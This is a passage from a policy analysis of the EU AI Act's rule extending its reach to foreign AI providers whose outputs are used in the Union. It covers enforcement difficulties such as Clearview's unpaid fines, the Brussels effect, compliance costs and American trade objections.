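These powers come from product safety law, and some of them do not suit the output rule. An authority cannot withdraw a system from the Union market if the system was never on it, and may not know that the system exists. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an argument by the legal scholars Veale and Borgesius that authorities would struggle to find undisclosed deep fakes, especially if citizens had few ways to complain. The right to complain partly addresses this objection, but a viewer who does not recognise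 a deep fake will not report it.

Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 22. As Yusifli explains, the representative checks that the system conforms to the Act, keeps its documentation for ten years and cooperates with the authorities. But the provider must make the appointment before making the system available on the Union market, so read literally, the duty does not apply to a provider whose system reaches the Union only through its output. A court could extend the duty, as it might extend the definition of "provider", by treating the first use of the output as the relevant moment. Even then, deployers would have no such duty, and neither would providers of systems that are not high-risk.

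The GDPR has no comparable gap. With some exceptions, Article 27 requires foreign companies to appoint a representative if they are subject to the law because they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them. So an authority investigating the contractor that ranks applicants for the Lyon retailer might find a GDPR representative to write to, but no representative under the AI Act.

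### Clearview's unpaid fines

Regulators have had little time to enforce the output rule, since the transparency duties are only a few months old and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The GDPR cases against Clearview are better evidence of what happens when regulators pursue a company with no assets in the EU.

The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying with its order, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI*, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had paid none of this €95.7 million when Solomon investigated in April 2025. The Austrian privacy group noyb said that October that the fines were still unpaid, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

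The authorities had trouble notifying Clearview of their decisions. Greece tried to serve its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody came to receive it. Italy also tried through its consulate, got no reply, and then sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission, as Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports. The duty to appoint a representative in the EU did little to help, because Clearview had never appointed one. The Dutch authority included this failure in its decision, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*.

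Serving the papers would not have been enough to collect the money. According to a 2021 study for the EDPB, cited by Solomon, many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative fines as binding. No treaty between the US and EU countries provides for collecting them. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not begin collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe, and one Greek official said, "We don't expect to get the payment." Fines under the AI Act are also administrative, so they would probably face the same obstacle.

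The British case has gone differently because Clearview fought it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The lower tribunal must still decide Clearview's challenge to the fine itself, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview seems to care more about its data than about the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

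Companies with offices in the EU can also be slow to pay. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million. But Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them, so the low figure partly reflects pending cases. When those cases end, the state can collect any fines the courts confirm, because the companies have offices and revenue in Europe.

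European authorities and campaigners have looked for other ways to pressure Clearview. The Dutch authority has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers in October 2025. Despite the headline, prosecutors must still decide whether to bring charges. A conviction could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, even if Austria never collected any money.

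The Dutch authority also warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face significant penalties for using Clearview's services. Putting pressure on customers may work better for the output rule, because outsourcing always involves a client in the Union. French authorities could not easily fine a contractor in India, but they could act against the Lyon retailer under the GDPR, and under the AI Act if the retailer counts as a deployer. The retailer would have good reason to demand compliance from the contractor or hire another.

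A deep fake that a foreign company posts on its own website involves no such client. Online platforms may spread it in Europe, but the European Commission does not regard platforms that merely pass on other people's content as deployers. It only encourages them to preserve the markings.

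## Does the rule spread EU standards, and what do trading partners object to?

If the contractor that ranks applicants for the Lyon retailer rebuilds its system to comply with the AI Act, it might use the same system for a client in Toronto, even though EU law would not require this. This would be an example of the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies adopt EU rules worldwide for commercial reasons, and de jure when other countries copy the rules into their own laws.

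The output rule differs from voluntary adoption of EU standards because it gives the contractor legal obligations for its work for the retailer. Some writers use "Brussels effect" for both. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, for instance, lists direct application abroad as one of four "Brussels effects" and imitation by foreign legislatures as another. But a foreign company that follows the Act because it is legally bound to is not evidence that other companies choose EU standards freely.

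### One product or two?

In their 2022 analysis of the Commission's draft, Siegmann and Anderljung explain why companies might apply EU rules where they don't have to. Once a company has built a compliant product for Europe, selling it everywhere may cost less than maintaining a second version. This is more likely if the EU market is too large to abandon, EU rules are stricter than others, and customers keep buying when compliance raises the price. It also depends on the cost of separate versions, which is highest when compliance affects an early step in development, such as the choice of training data, because the company must then maintain two systems from that point on.

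On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to adopt EU requirements outside the Union for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal tools. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional.

The output rule closes the outsourcing loophole, which should strengthen the incentive to offer a single product in all markets. But the incentive depends on how well a company can track where its outputs go. The contractor knows which rankings go to Lyon, so it can run a compliant system for the retailer and a cheaper one for Toronto. The developer of an image generator cannot know where each image will end up, so if "used" is read literally, its safest course would be to mark every image it produces anywhere. The Commission's Article 50 guidelines excuse unforeseeable use, which removes much of that pressure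 and some of the Brussels effect.

Companies can also make a version for Europe alone. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists this among the limits of the Brussels effect, which requires a product that companies cannot easily vary by market. In March 2024, for example, Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, but not elsewhere at the time, to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms.

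Foreign companies can also withhold their products from the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images as well as text. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence still let people in the EU use products that others had built with those models. A company that partially withdraws an AI system in this way takes a risk, because the output rule may still apply to it if customers elsewhere send the system's outputs to Europe.

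Neither example was a response to the output rule. The FII Institute, a Saudi-based foundation, cites a broader survey on AI regulation, covering over 1,000 technology firms, in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third removed features to comply. Most of these companies were close to the EU market, so the figures are weak evidence about companies that only send outputs there.

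### What companies say they follow

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, offers the broadest evidence of a de facto effect. It covers 2,972 companies, selected mainly for their size and exposure to AI-related risks to workers. Only 13 per cent said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. Of these, 53 per cent cited the AI Act, while 12 per cent cited the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

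According to the report, nearly half of the companies citing the Act operate outside the EU. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* cites a later analysis by the Foundation, which counts 2,973 companies and finds that 47 per cent of those citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

These percentages describe a small group. Thirteen per cent of the sample is about 386 companies, of which about 205 cite the Act. About 96 of those, or roughly 3 per cent of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. The report's regional breakdown lists 676 companies in Europe, not counting the UK. Even if all of them were in the EU, roughly 16 per cent of EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 4 per cent of companies elsewhere.

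Hajdari's article opens with the claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. These 96 companies are based outside the Union, but the Act can bind companies based anywhere, and the article's details suggest that it binds many of them. About 34 (35 per cent) are American, and Hajdari describes the North American group as mostly technology and healthcare firms with a significant presence in the EU market. About another quarter are British, Swiss or Norwegian firms, which have close commercial ties to the Union.

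Some of the 96 may well have no obligations under the Act and cite it as a useful model. The study does not separate them from the others, so it cannot show how many companies adopted EU standards by choice.

Citing a law also doesn't amount to complying with it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO measured what companies publish about themselves, using a large language model to search their annual reports, policies and websites for explicit statements. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Only 12.4 per cent of the whole sample reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Hajdari reports that even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

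A company could cite the Act in its annual report and still apply it only in Europe. Better evidence of a de facto effect would be a company that follows the Act's requirements when serving customers in a country such as Brazil, even though it could lawfully and cheaply do otherwise. For high-risk systems, such evidence will be scarce until the requirements apply in December 2027.

### Which countries have followed?

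Few governments have copied the Act, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. It named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's risk-based model, but Canada's bill later lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The following month, Switzerland's government decided to amend laws sector by sector instead of adopting a general AI law. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Siegmann and Anderljung expected more imitation from countries that trade heavily with the EU, though only of parts of the Act.

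South Korea has a broad AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it requires some large foreign companies to appoint a representative there. Its reach is comparable to the output rule's, but it depends on effects, whereas EU lawmakers dropped the reference to effects from their recital. The logo that a British designer makes for a Moroccan client might be "used" in Seoul without affecting anyone there in a way that would concern a Korean regulator.

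China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it does not comply. A foreign contractor that sends a ranking to one Chinese employer is not offering a service to the public, so in this respect the measures are narrower than the output rule.

South Korea and China also regulate foreign AI systems, but they did not necessarily take the idea from the AI Act. Competition and data protection laws had already applied to foreign companies for years.

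### Compliance costs and fines

Most published criticism from outside the EU is American. Official objections to the output rule from China, Japan, the UK or Switzerland are hard to find.

In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. By one count, American organisations had produced 40 foundation models, also called general-purpose models, and European organisations had produced three. American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. Chinese companies sell little AI in Europe, so they spend little on complying with the Act. Nagrath fears that they will use the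 savings to catch up with the United States and expand in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

This is an objection to the Act as a whole. The companies Nagrath has in mind sell their products in Europe, so Article 2(1)(a) would cover them even without the output rule. Many of the figures also concern general-purpose models, which the output rule does not mention.

The EU replies that it treats domestic and foreign firms equally. Under Recital 21 of the Act, the rules should apply to providers without discrimination, wherever they are established. A Chinese company with Microsoft's European sales and products would have the same duties as Microsoft. American companies pay more in total because they sell more. This answers the charge of discrimination, but not Nagrath's concern that compliance takes money from research. Nagrath does not estimate how much, so the effect on competition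 with China is hard to judge.

Nagrath also objects to basing fines on worldwide turnover. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its projected annual AI revenue was about $13 billion, some of it from infrastructure that the Act does not regulate. A fine could reach almost $20 billion under the 7 per cent ceiling for banned practices, which is more than the projected AI revenue, and about $8.5 billion under the 3 per cent ceiling for most other breaches.

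These are maximums, and the Act requires penalties to be proportionate. The same formula applies to European groups such as SAP and Siemens. A fine based only on EU revenue might not deter a very large company with a small European business.

The objection is stronger for companies covered only by the output rule, because they may have little connection with Europe. If the Lyon retailer's contractor earns €50,000 from the retailer and risks a fine of up to €300,000, the maximum fine is six times what it earns in the Union. Authorities could impose less, but the contractor cannot know in advance whether they will, and may prefer to drop the client.

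### Rules without a vote

In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Bhatti (2026) objects that countries feel compelled to adopt EU rules to gain access to EU markets, while European policymakers celebrate the result as a diplomatic success. Bhatti writes for the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's sister organisation.

Bhatti's complaint is about the Brussels effect in general. When a country copies the Act, its own legislature at least decides to do so, even if it feels it has little choice. The output rule applies without any such decision, so a contractor in Nairobi that scores borrowers for a bank in Milan comes under a law on which neither Kenyan voters nor their parliament had any say.

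The EU can reply, as in the Lyon case, that its lawmakers are responsible for the people the system assesses. Exporters of toys and medicines also have to meet the standards of countries where they cannot vote.

That reply and the argument that the rule prevents circumvention are both weaker when an output reaches Europe without the company's knowledge. The objection that the output rule's scope is uncertain therefore remains largely unanswered for high-risk systems, which the Article 50 guidelines do not cover.

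### Suppliers with few lawyers

Uncertainty about whether the Act applies is a greater burden for small companies, because they are less able to pay for advice. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* examines this problem by applying the same business scenarios to South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It finds that these countries' existing laws on data protection, banking and cybersecurity help companies prepare but do not make clear whether the Act covers them.

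The output rule does not apply to an African bank that buys an AI system from a European vendor and uses it only at home, but the vendor may still require the bank to follow restrictions and monitor the system. An African company that labels data or tests models for a European provider may also have to meet demands based on the Act, even if it is not a provider or deployer itself. Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems and some of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply.

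These contracts spread EU standards in a way that falls between legal obligation and voluntary adoption. The Act does not bind the supplier directly, but the client cannot comply without the supplier's help. Clients may also ask for more than the Act requires. An EU bank, for example, might request test results, records and advance notice of changes partly because other EU laws regulate its outsourcing. A large supplier can negotiate over these requests, but a start-up that builds on another company's model may be unable to provide the evidence because it does not know how the developer trained or tested the model.

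The study recommends that the European AI Office issue guidance for companies outside the EU, and that EU clients keep their demands proportionate. It is a desk study of hypothetical companies, so it shows how the pressure could arise but not how many suppliers have lost business. The lower maximum fines for smaller companies do not help a supplier whose client chooses someone else.

### American trade action

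The US government's recent trade complaints have concentrated on EU digital laws other than the AI Act. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other measures. In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that the administration wanted "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). In June, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) proposed investigating the DMA if talks failed.

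In July, a group of US lawmakers asked President Trump to open an investigation into the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which regulates content on online platforms. They argued that the two laws fall disproportionately on Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The Commission has consistently rejected that claim.

On 23 July, the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Greer called the fine part of an increasingly aggressive approach to American technology firms and said that two other recent measures under the Digital Markets Act amounted to forced technology transfer. The next day, Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices, citing the fines on Google, Apple and other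 companies, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Trump's announcement did not start the legal procedure. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, explained that USTR would generally still have to publish a notice, define the scope of the investigation and invite comments. By 27 July USTR had not done so, and it was unclear whether the investigation would cover only the Google case, the whole DMA or other digital laws as well.

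USTR does not appear to have published such a notice by early December. Its later investigations cover other matters, including the EU's carbon import tax, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. In November, USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The AI Act could still become part of a digital investigation, but the disputes that led to Trump's announcement were about the DMA and the Digital Services Act, with no visible role for the output rule.

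European AI companies could still suffer from American retaliation. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* describes an earlier threat over EU digital policy, in which USTR said that US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. USTR named the French AI developer Mistral among the European companies that had long enjoyed open access to the American market.

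The Commission responded to Trump's July announcement by welcoming talks. Its chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, said the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" during the talks, according to Euronews (2026).
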